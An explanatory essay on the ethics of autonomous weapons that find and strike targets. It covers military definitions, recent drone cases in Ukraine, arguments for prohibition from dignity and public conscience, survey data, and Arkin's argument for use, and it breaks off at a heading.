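# The ethics of trusting autonomous agents with reconnaissance and fire control

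## How machines share the work of finding and attacking targets

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, most of them for use against missiles, aircraft or submarines. They are now building groups of drones and computer programs that divide up the work of searching for targets, choosing among them and attacking them, with one person commanding the whole group. Governments, soldiers, lawyers, philosophers, campaigners and AI companies disagree about whether people may hand this work over to machines. The disagreement is partly about killing and partly about what a commander would need to know about a machine before relying on it.

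Reconnaissance means searching for, identifying and tracking possible targets. Fire control means assigning a weapon to a target, aiming it, and timing or withholding the attack. The programs that do either job are called agents, and they can run as standalone software or aboard a vehicle. A person sets the goal, and the agent chooses the steps to reach it, such as the route or the order of search.

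### The kill chain

Militaries use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the parts that weapon designers have automated over the years. These include acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, prioritizing them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition over the last stretch.

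In a hypothetical case, a commander orders a team of machines to stop rocket-carrying vehicles from leaving a town. The team has several reconnaissance drones with cameras, several armed drones, and two agents that run on a computer at the command post. The fusion agent combines the reconnaissance drones' reports and ranks the vehicles, and the fire-control agent assigns armed drones to them. One person supervises the whole team from a screen. People still live in the town, so buses, delivery vans and farm trucks loaded with pipe also use the roads out of it.

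| Step | What happens at the town | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Reconnaissance drones watch the roads and pick out moving vehicles | Reconnaissance |
| Identify | Software labels each vehicle: launcher, lorry, bus | Reconnaissance |
| Track | The drones keep each vehicle in view and pass it from one camera to the next | Reconnaissance |
| Rank | The fusion agent merges the reports and orders the vehicles by likelihood and urgency | Between the two |
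| Assign | The fire-control agent matches an armed drone to a vehicle | Fire control |
| Authorise | The supervisor approves the attack, or only watches, or has no part in it | Fire control |
| Attack | The armed drone flies out, aims, and strikes or breaks off | Fire control |
| Assess | A reconnaissance drone looks at the result | Reconnaissance again |

Ranking targets falls somewhere between finding them and choosing which to attack. An unordered list of vehicles on a road is only information. But if the list is ranked and its top entry goes straight to an agent that assigns weapons, the ranking largely determines the target before the supervisor looks at the screen. Labels can also come to look more certain than they are. The software may have labeled a truck "launcher" with middling confidence, but the supervisor sees only a line on a list with an armed drone already assigned to it.

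### Who selects the target

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. This classification does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is or whether it flies itself. CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it.

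In the town example, if the supervisor marks three vehicles and the armed drones can attack only those three, the system is semi-autonomous. If the supervisor instead passes on the commander's order and the agents work out which vehicles it covers, the system is autonomous, even though a person specified the type of target, the place and the purpose.

The term "target groups" is broader than it seems. The American CBU-105 is an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition finds and attacks its own vehicle, across as much as 15 acres. US forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous because a person picks the group. A weapon can therefore determine which vehicle it destroys, with the people inside, and still fall under the more permissive rules for semi-autonomous weapons.

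A decision-support system does less on paper. It recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The fusion agent would be one if its ranked list went to the supervisor and nowhere else. (Some analysts argue that software of this kind already belongs in the category of weapons.)

A second vocabulary describes the person's position. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only monitor and halt attacks, and a human out of the loop does neither. The two vocabularies don't correspond exactly, and writers often conflate them. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), for instance, treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. CNAS classifies the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems as autonomous weapons, although a person supervises them and can override them. CNAS's usage is more useful here, because a weapon that selects its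 own targets does so whether or not someone is watching.

*Warfare* argues that being able to switch a sentry gun on and off does not put a commander on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself once it is on. The entry says much the same of the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which may permit human control but work far faster than a person can monitor and react. So a person can officially be on the loop but have no time to intervene.

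### Three duties in the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever machinery is used. Its duties fall on people and states, not software, though people can use software well or badly in meeting them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, gives the fullest statement of the three duties that matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may therefore target the truck with launch tubes but not the farm truck with pipes, even if the two look alike from above. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume under the Protocol that he is.

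Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A launcher stuck in traffic next to a full bus is a military objective, but hitting it there may be a crime. Civilian harm and military advantage are different kinds of things, and the treaty gives no formula for comparing them.

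Attackers must take precautions when planning and carrying out an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a means and a moment that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. Waiting until the launcher has passed the last houses might be such a precaution. The duty lasts until the attackers can no longer change or stop the strike, so it matters whether anyone can still reach the drone.

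*Warfare* notes that people disagree about whether machines can work within these limits now or ever will. Many states and campaigners want an additional standard, meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and direct a weapon's use well enough to be responsible for it.

### Eighty years of automatic weapons

Machines were finding and attacking targets before AI. CNAS starts its history in May 1943, when the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo dropped from aircraft, first went into combat. It listened for German submarines through hydrophones around its middle and homed in on the sound. From the late 1950s a network called SAGE ran the air defence of the continental United States. It took in reports from radars around the edge of the country, generated tracks of the aircraft they had seen, and showed operators which defences were close enough to intercept. At first the operators gave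 the orders, but later SAGE could send updates to the firing units with no person in between. SAGE had roughly the same roles as the team at the town: a fusion agent, a fire-control agent and a supervisor.

Patriot and Aegis followed in the 1980s. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large and fast for operators to handle. Both can also revert quickly to human control, which matters when friendly aircraft are nearby.

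Such weapons were tolerable mostly because of where they worked. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 sat anchored in deep water, detected submarines by their sound, and released a torpedo at any it classed as hostile, without human approval. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for missile launchers that fired and then hid, worked over land. It could search 62 square miles and destroy anything matching its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or the duration of the mission grew.

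This CNAS paper defends American practice, so readers may want to slightly discount its picture of a careful Pentagon. LOCAAS is still the closest precedent for the town. It too was meant to look for launchers on the ground among other vehicles, but its owners would not use it for that job.

### Orchestrators

The newer element is the orchestrator, software that turns a commander's order into tasks for many machines and coordinates them. Armies need it because they can't staff thousands of drones at current crew sizes. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a single small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people to operate: a pilot for each aircraft involved, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who makes the decisions.

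On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that takes a commander's intent by voice, text or touch and translates it into action by vehicles of different kinds and makes. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced the contest in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) and ran it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs that group, wants people to give orders "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" rather than through menus. Vendors advance through a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and those that fail one drop out.

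Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives examples of the orders that entrants must handle. Some are simple, such as putting five craft into a formation. Another tells the machines to hold position, save their batteries and await orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". That order doesn't define a threat, so the system has to determine what counts as one. The commander at the town might say "stop the rocket trucks, stay clear of the hospital, check with me if you're unsure". To follow that order, an orchestrator would have to set a distance for "clear" and a numerical threshold for "unsure".

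The contest rules also require the orchestrator to keep working when communications come and go. It must give operators a realistic picture of the links and of what the machines are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Without that picture, a supervisor may believe he can still stop an attack after the link has been lost.

Earlier American swarm trials were modest. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that the Navy's SWARM event put about a dozen boats through very simple manoeuvres, and that the manoeuvres in its LOCUST event were choreographed. Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of highly autonomous drones quickly, missed an important delivery goal. The prize is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, but it doesn't show that a working orchestrator of this kind is in service.

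A small experiment from the same week shows how much descriptions of the same system can differ. On 8 January the Pentagon ran its first "Swarm Forge" test, in which a leader drone and three expendable followers struck three mock tanks almost at once. The narrator of the official video said that the leader would identify what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated the targets and left the rest to the AI. The system was autonomous if the narrator was right and semi-autonomous if Auterion was, and the footage would look the same in either case.

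### Delta

Ukraine uses related software, called Delta, every day. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. CSIS describes how it gained applications one at a time, as units needed them, for keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, streaming live video with AI analysis, and sending secure messages. It now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, microphones, electronic-warfare sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who send reports through a chatbot. Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone and uses up hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and Delta gives it a common system for managing them. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza, which civilian developers created.

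CSIS calls Delta an orchestration layer, which is fair if the term covers anything that ties many platforms together. In the town example, Delta would provide the map and do much of the fusion agent's job, but people would still pick the targets and fly most of the drones. CSIS writes that such software will "eventually" carry autonomous decisions along the whole kill chain. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian AI performs separate functions, such as recognising a target in footage or steering the last part of a flight, and typically does not find, select and engage targets as one process.

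### The V2U and the strike at Zaporizhzhia

Russia's V2U attack drone is the usual example of a weapon that selects its own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's defence intelligence service published an account of the drone's components and said its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets by itself using AI. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that, according to the service, Russian forces were actively using the drone on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the service suggested that the drone can compare its camera's view with stored images of the terrain, which would let it navigate when satellite signals fail.

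It seems well established that the V2U exists and that Russia flies it, but what it does in its final minutes of flight is much less certain. The claim that it selects its own targets comes from one side in the war, and a computer able to run such software does not show that the software picked any particular target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in the same month, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A CSIS paper from a year later says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia's "fully autonomous" V2U comes closest, but a few pages on it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" means something different in each. Perhaps it does, since selecting a target at the end of a programmed route requires much less autonomy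 than planning the route, finding the target and choosing how to strike it.

The best-documented case so far involves a different drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators who spoke to *The New York Times* believe it was operating without a human operator. The Molniya drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code that showed what kinds of object it would attack. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes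 that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia but that it is available on resale markets.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it selected a target on its final approach. It used software that its makers had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone then failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killed civilians.

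A weakness of the account is that it relies on Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article does not show the one that killed. Even if every detail is right, "fully autonomous", the phrase in several headlines, needs care. A person chose the petrol station and the drone chose the tank there, which is similar to a person choosing a column of armour and the CBU-105's munitions choosing the vehicles. Whether the Pentagon's definition would make the Molniya autonomous depends on whether a petrol station counts as a "specific target group". On this account, the three people died because a person sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city and the drone could not fly round a building, not because software mistook them for something else. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it back.

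### Fielded, tested, announced

Across the front as a whole, Meduza reports, both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that an operator has already chosen. Software that chooses the target is still experimental on both sides. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has tested it over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and as of late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

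Statements since then suggest wider use, though most come from sources with an interest in promoting the technology. Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state agency, reports that Deputy Defence Minister Yevkurov said in late August that the army was increasing its use of small drones that find and strike targets themselves. In *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), a September article for the Russian state outlet RT, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, is reported as conceding that Russia is ahead. According to the article, Russia has autonomous V2U and Molniya drones, its software can recognise a soldier by the weapon he carries, and Ukraine does not yet use the technology on a large scale. Because this concession was reported by Russian state media, it carries less weight than an admission from a Ukrainian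 adviser normally would.

Observers who are more independent are cautious. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in late September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years. In late November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, by Ukrainian researchers, stated as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and keep going after the link breaks. It attributed to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some of these weapons now search for and choose their own targets.

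Public evidence suggests that machines that divide the whole job among themselves, as the team at the town does, are even further off. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted such a swarm since 2021. Its planned Grom aircraft would command up to ten small drones, some scouting and some attacking, which would redistribute tasks and replace one another in flight. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Kronshtadt sought another company's help with swarm software in 2023 and that Grom was still in development in 2024. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that anyone had deployed a swarm of this type, and Ukrainian military personnel interviewed by CSIS could not confirm one either. Russia has readily sent half-finished systems into combat in this war, so if it had a swarm that worked even moderately well, Ukrainian soldiers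 would probably have encountered it by now.

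## The case for prohibiting weapons that choose human targets

People who want a prohibition usually hold that a machine should not choose a person to kill, even when it chooses correctly and the person is an enemy soldier whom the law of war allows the other side to shoot. Better software would not resolve this objection, though it could resolve many others, such as the concern that a weapon might mistake a farm truck for a rocket launcher. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, both want a treaty banning weapons that choose human targets.

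Governments first discussed the idea in an international forum in May 2013, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the British campaign group Article 36. Christof Heyns, a law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned the Human Rights Council of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause". His written report is more careful than his speech. He grants that such weapons could comply with the law of war in some circumstances, and that they would not kill out of revenge, panic or spite, but he asks whether it might still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill and when. If it is, he argues, nothing can justify using them, even proof that they save lives on average.

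### A decision somebody has to make

Heyns draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who made the case for a ban in 2012. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Killing a person is permissible, even in war, only if some human being decides to do it and takes on the moral cost of that death.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a person as its target, no human being decides to kill that person.
3. The weapon can't stand in for a human being, because it has no morality and no life of its own to lose.
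4. So the weapon kills without the decision that killing requires, and that wrongs the person it kills.

None of these steps depends on error rates. Heyns compares killing with judging, noting that people let machines call the lines at a tennis match but not decide court cases, and that legal systems avoid trying defendants in their absence. A formula that convicted the guilty more reliably than juries do would still deny the accused a trial. The first premise protects what is usually called "dignity", a person's standing as someone whose death another person has to reckon with.

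Asaro also makes the argument in legal terms. He reads the law of war as implicitly requiring a human being to decide to use lethal force, and concludes that any death a machine decides on is arbitrary and violates the right to life. Heyns supports this with a line in the 1907 Hague Convention that requires combatants "to be commanded by a person". The line is weak support, because the drafters wanted to distinguish organised forces from armed bands, and an officer who releases an autonomous weapon is arguably commanding it.

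In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that the decision to kill someone matters even if the result is the same. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, whatever we do to a person we must do to him as a person, in a way he could recognise as directed at him. On this view, the ban on attacking civilians has a purpose beyond limiting deaths. An attacker who asks whether she may kill a particular man has already acknowledged him as a fellow human being, but when a machine selects the targets, nobody on the attacking side asks that question.

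### Missiles and mines

The difficulty is defining what it means to decide to kill a person. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates may not know who is there, and a soldier who lays a mine does not choose whom it will kill. Sparrow raises both examples as objections to his own argument. If the officer and the soldier have made the decision that the first premise requires, so has a commander who releases an autonomous weapon, since she has decided that whoever fits a certain description will die. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, among others, has made this reply. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

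The CAPTOR mine is a harder case for Heyns than any missile. It could sink a submarine with everyone aboard long after the people who laid it had left, yet few people have ever objected to it on the sailors' behalf.

A defender of the argument can accept the comparison and condemn mines too. Heyns says that handing machines power over life and death is among the reasons states banned landmines. But the Mine Ban Treaty covers only mines meant for people. Mines meant for vehicles remain lawful, though they also kill without anyone choosing the victim. The treaty's supporters mostly wanted to stop mines from maiming civilians years after a war.

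Or the defender can say that a more capable machine comes between the officer and the victim in a way that a mine does not. Sparrow has some sympathy with this. The more the makers praise a weapon's ability to make complex choices, the harder it is to call it a mere tool for carrying out somebody's intention. The same thought leads to the worry that nobody could fairly answer for the deaths. The defender's reply fits some cases well. At the town, a commander who says "stop the rocket trucks" and leaves an orchestrator to work out which vehicles and people that covers has decided rather little. A commander who releases one munition against launchers on one empty stretch of road, for ten minutes, has decided nearly everything, even though that weapon also selects its own targets. The second premise is therefore truer of some attacks than of others, which is awkward for anyone who wants to prohibit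 a whole class of weapon.

The philosopher Leonard Kahn generalizes this objection in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023). He argues that supporters of prohibition have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. He adds that people dispute what dignity means, and that a total ban looks implausible where limited use would serve a good cause. Kahn proposes instead that a machine respects dignity if it behaves as a responsible combatant would, attacking only out of military necessity, telling combatants from others, never aiming at noncombatants and keeping incidental harm to a minimum. An army could apply that test, but a sufficiently accurate machine passes it by definition, so the test leaves out what Heyns was asking about.

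Sparrow retreats to a more modest position. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Custom partly determines what counts as mutilation, even though the duty to respect the dead doesn't depend on custom. In the same way, if most people see sending a robot to kill a man as contempt for his life, then an officer who sends one treats him with contempt, whatever she feels about him. This version survives the comparison with missiles because people may view missiles differently. But the wrong now depends on public opinion, and Sparrow admits that this leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

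### Whether the victims would mind

People under attack may care about their chances of survival and very little about who or what chose them as targets. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in The Strategy Bridge, argues that if these systems reduce some of the cruelty and pain of war, it is reasonable to ask whether dehumanising war is really so bad. The *Response* to Sparrow goes further, arguing that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, then sending the machines is consistent with any ordinary idea of respect.

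In response, Sparrow takes up a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. He calls this preference coerced, because the civilians did nothing to bring the war on themselves and could only choose between two ways of being put at risk. He also argues that doing better than soldiers is not good enough, since nobody can excuse the negligent killing of two civilians by pointing out that other fighters would have killed three.

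These answers show that an army can't claim the civilians' permission and that it still wrongs the people it negligently kills, but they fall short of what he wants because they don't show that it should choose the method that kills more civilians. The families living in the town have a large stake in whether two or three people die, and it seems strange to protect their dignity by overruling them.

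The dignity argument is stronger when the victim is an enemy soldier. He doesn't benefit from the lower risk to civilians, and an effective machine increases his own risk. Heyns explicitly included enemy fighters in his question, and a reply about civilian casualties doesn't address that part of it.

### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered an argument that does not depend on a theory of dignity. A good soldier shoots an enemy because he is a combatant and holds fire on a farmer because she is not. A machine might make the same choices, or better ones, but it would only be matching inputs to outputs, not acting for those reasons. They conclude that something is morally missing from its killing even if it never makes a mistake.

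The idea has some appeal. If two soldiers obey every rule, one because he respects the rules and the other because he enjoys killing and has found a legal way to do it, most people would rather their country didn't send the second.

Real soldiers, though, often kill because they are frightened, angry about a dead friend, or copying the man next to them. People don't call it murder when a terrified conscript shoots an enemy who is shooting at him. A machine has no cruel motives, so in that respect it seems better than a soldier who enjoys killing. A defender of prohibition can correctly reply that the conscript could have acted for good reasons and that others can demand this of him, but that is little comfort to the man he shot.

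A second, more damaging reply is that the reasons that matter may be the commander's. If the weapon is the commander's instrument, it no more needs to act for the right reasons than a bullet does. This is the dispute about missiles again, and the right-reasons argument depends on an answer to it. Even with an answer, the argument's conclusion is limited. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser held that a machine's decisions would be deficient in at least one respect, but something deficient in one respect can still be the best choice available. The *Response* to Sparrow, which defends using machines where they would spare civilians, refers to the 2015 paper as its writers' own earlier work, so they evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

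Heyns's United Nations report contains a related argument that holds up better. The law of war permits soldiers to kill certain people but doesn't require them to, and soldiers sometimes let a lawful target go. A machine built to meet the legal minimum would do only that every time. Heyns worries that armies would lose the grace and compassion that some human soldiers show.

In *War and Technology*, French retells a case from Somalia in 1992. Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel, had orders to destroy three tanks beside a poor settlement. The tanks' turrets swung towards his unit, and his crews begged to fire first. Something made him hesitate, and he refused. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. They had been playing in the tanks, which the enemy had abandoned overnight.

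This story deserves somewhat less weight as evidence because the colonel avoided a mistake, which makes it partly about accuracy, and because nobody counts the officers who hesitated and lost their crews. Still, a turret swinging round is about as clear a sign of attack as a battlefield offers, and a machine following sensible rules would probably have fired. Designers could build in some restraint. Heyns notes that a robot with no survival instinct could move closer and fire only after being fired on, which would spare people whom a frightened soldier would kill. But that would not help people in situations the designers hadn't foreseen. The argument from mercy is a good reason to keep a person able to call off an attack, though it is less clearly a reason to forbid the weapon.

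### People as data

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots objects to the way these weapons identify people, which it calls "digital dehumanisation". The software represents a person as a set of sensor readings: a heat source of a certain size, a gait, a shape in the hands. It compares these with a profile that somebody wrote or trained months earlier, and if they match well enough, the weapon attacks. The person can't explain himself, and the software ignores anything about him that the profile leaves out. If Russian software does recognise soldiers by their weapons, as RT reported, then it identifies a soldier as a person-shaped object next to a rifle-shaped one.

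However, war has always reduced people to categories. A sniper identifies a target by uniform, and a drone pilot may see a person only as a dozen grey pixels. The law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, whatever each has done individually. The objection to reducing people to categories also applies to decision-support software that ranks people as targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave much of the practice in place.

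The complaint is strongest where the target category is unclear. A profile can capture a rocket launcher, which has a fairly stable appearance, better than a fighter without a uniform, who differs from his neighbour mainly in what he is doing and why. The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. French gives the example of medical triage software that makes fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underrates one race's chances of survival. She thinks using it would be unethical, since the kind of error matters as well as the number. A targeting profile that treated one community's ordinary clothes or tools as signs of a fighter would be wrong in the same way, even if it made few errors overall.

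The argument is much stronger outside war. Human rights law allows the police to kill only as a last resort, to protect life from an imminent threat. Officers may not shoot people for belonging to a group, so a weapon cannot lawfully select people by matching them to a profile. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, as well as the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. The case for prohibition covers border control and the policing of protests as well as battlefields.

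Heyns had raised the same danger in 2013. He wrote that armed drones had moved easily beyond recognised battlefields, and that a government could turn autonomous weapons on demonstrators or domestic enemies. He also cited the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. That last point holds under any view of what machines are, because rulers who order a massacre have always needed people willing to carry it out, and those people sometimes refuse.

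A supporter of military use can accept all this and call for a ban on police use alone. Such a ban may be hard to maintain, since the same drone can do both jobs and a government short of loyal troops has a strong reason to borrow it from the army. Still, this danger justifies strict domestic rules and has little bearing on whether to prohibit a weapon that finds and attacks launchers on a front line.

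### Public conscience

Since 1899, treaties on the law of war have included the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. Where no treaty rule applies, the clause leaves civilians and soldiers under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". In his United Nations report, Heyns treats the clause as prohibiting weapons that offend that conscience. Other lawyers read it as a reminder that older rules still apply where treaties do not. No court has outlawed a weapon on the basis of the clause alone.

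If the clause does have that force, it matters what the public's conscience is. It also matters for Sparrow's argument, which depends on widespread revulsion. The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In the most extreme use, an AI-controlled defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated their agreement with moral statements about autonomous weapons, again from 1 to 7. The table gives average scores for three of the uses and one of the statements.

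| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
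| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Campaigners could cite the last column, and also the fact that people in every country rated the fully autonomous use least appropriate of the six. But only the British average falls below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. People strongly agree that machines should never do this, yet on average they rate a machine that does it as slightly more appropriate than not.

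The wording may explain part of the gap. "Defence system" and "enemy units" could suggest a battery shooting at tanks or missiles rather than a drone hunting a man on foot. Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive example would have brought out more of the principled opposition. The averages probably also overstate the weapon's popularity somewhat, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China.

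People may also agree with sweeping moral statements that they don't hold to in particular cases. Taiwanese respondents to the survey may have done this on another subject. They gave an average of 5.48 to the statement that military force is never justified, but also 5.31 to the statement that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using force, to stop attacks by expansionist states. A score of 6 for "machines should never" deserves similar caution.

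Respondents with stronger moral objections approved of the autonomous weapon less, but only modestly. Jungherr and colleagues measured each attitude in standard deviations, a unit for how widely answers spread around the average. Respondents one standard deviation higher in principled opposition rated the weapon 0.17 points lower, while those one standard deviation higher in their belief that AI benefits society rated it 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses together, principled opposition made almost no difference.

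Campaigners can fairly say that conscience means considered judgement, which an online panel answering quickly doesn't supply. But then they need some other evidence of what the public conscience is, and Sparrow can't easily make this objection because he relied on an earlier poll of Americans. These numbers suggest that the public is uneasy about removing humans from the use of lethal force, but they only weakly support calling such weapons evil in themselves.

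The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many more people have lived with armed drones overhead. Sparrow concedes that revulsion may fade once autonomous weapons become familiar in war, as it did with artillery and submarines. If his argument is right, a weapon could then stop being disrespectful even though the weapon itself hadn't changed.

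## The case for using autonomous weapons

Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and some of them then kill people whom the law protects. The best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons starts from this fact and concludes that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), and the US Army helped to pay for his research. He doesn't expect the machines to be perfect, but he thinks people have set a low standard.

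### Soldiers as the standard

Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 report by the Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

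A machine has no anger and needn't protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target, even at the risk of being shot. Arkin expects machines to have better sensors than human eyes and to combine reports faster than people can. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the view that this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Machines serving alongside soldiers could also report the soldiers' crimes, which might deter some crimes.

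Several of these advantages don't require autonomy. A remotely piloted drone can carry the same sensors and record the same crimes, and no pilot dies when it is lost. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, suggests that drone pilots may feel less frustration, peer pressure and desire for revenge than troops on the battlefield. Arkin worries that distance also makes killing feel unreal. Still, the fair comparison for an autonomous drone is often a remote pilot rather than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, and its advantage over the pilot is much smaller.

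The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger weakens restraint, but it is poor evidence about targeting because it counts kicks and broken property, not how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. Arkin also lists motives that lead people to kill civilians, including genocide, revenge, punishment and profit, and remarks that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But governments and commanders often adopt genocide and punishment as policy, and an autonomous weapon will carry out that policy without feeling any hatred itself. His argument is therefore much stronger for crimes that soldiers commit on their own than for crimes that their superiors order.

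### The ethical governor

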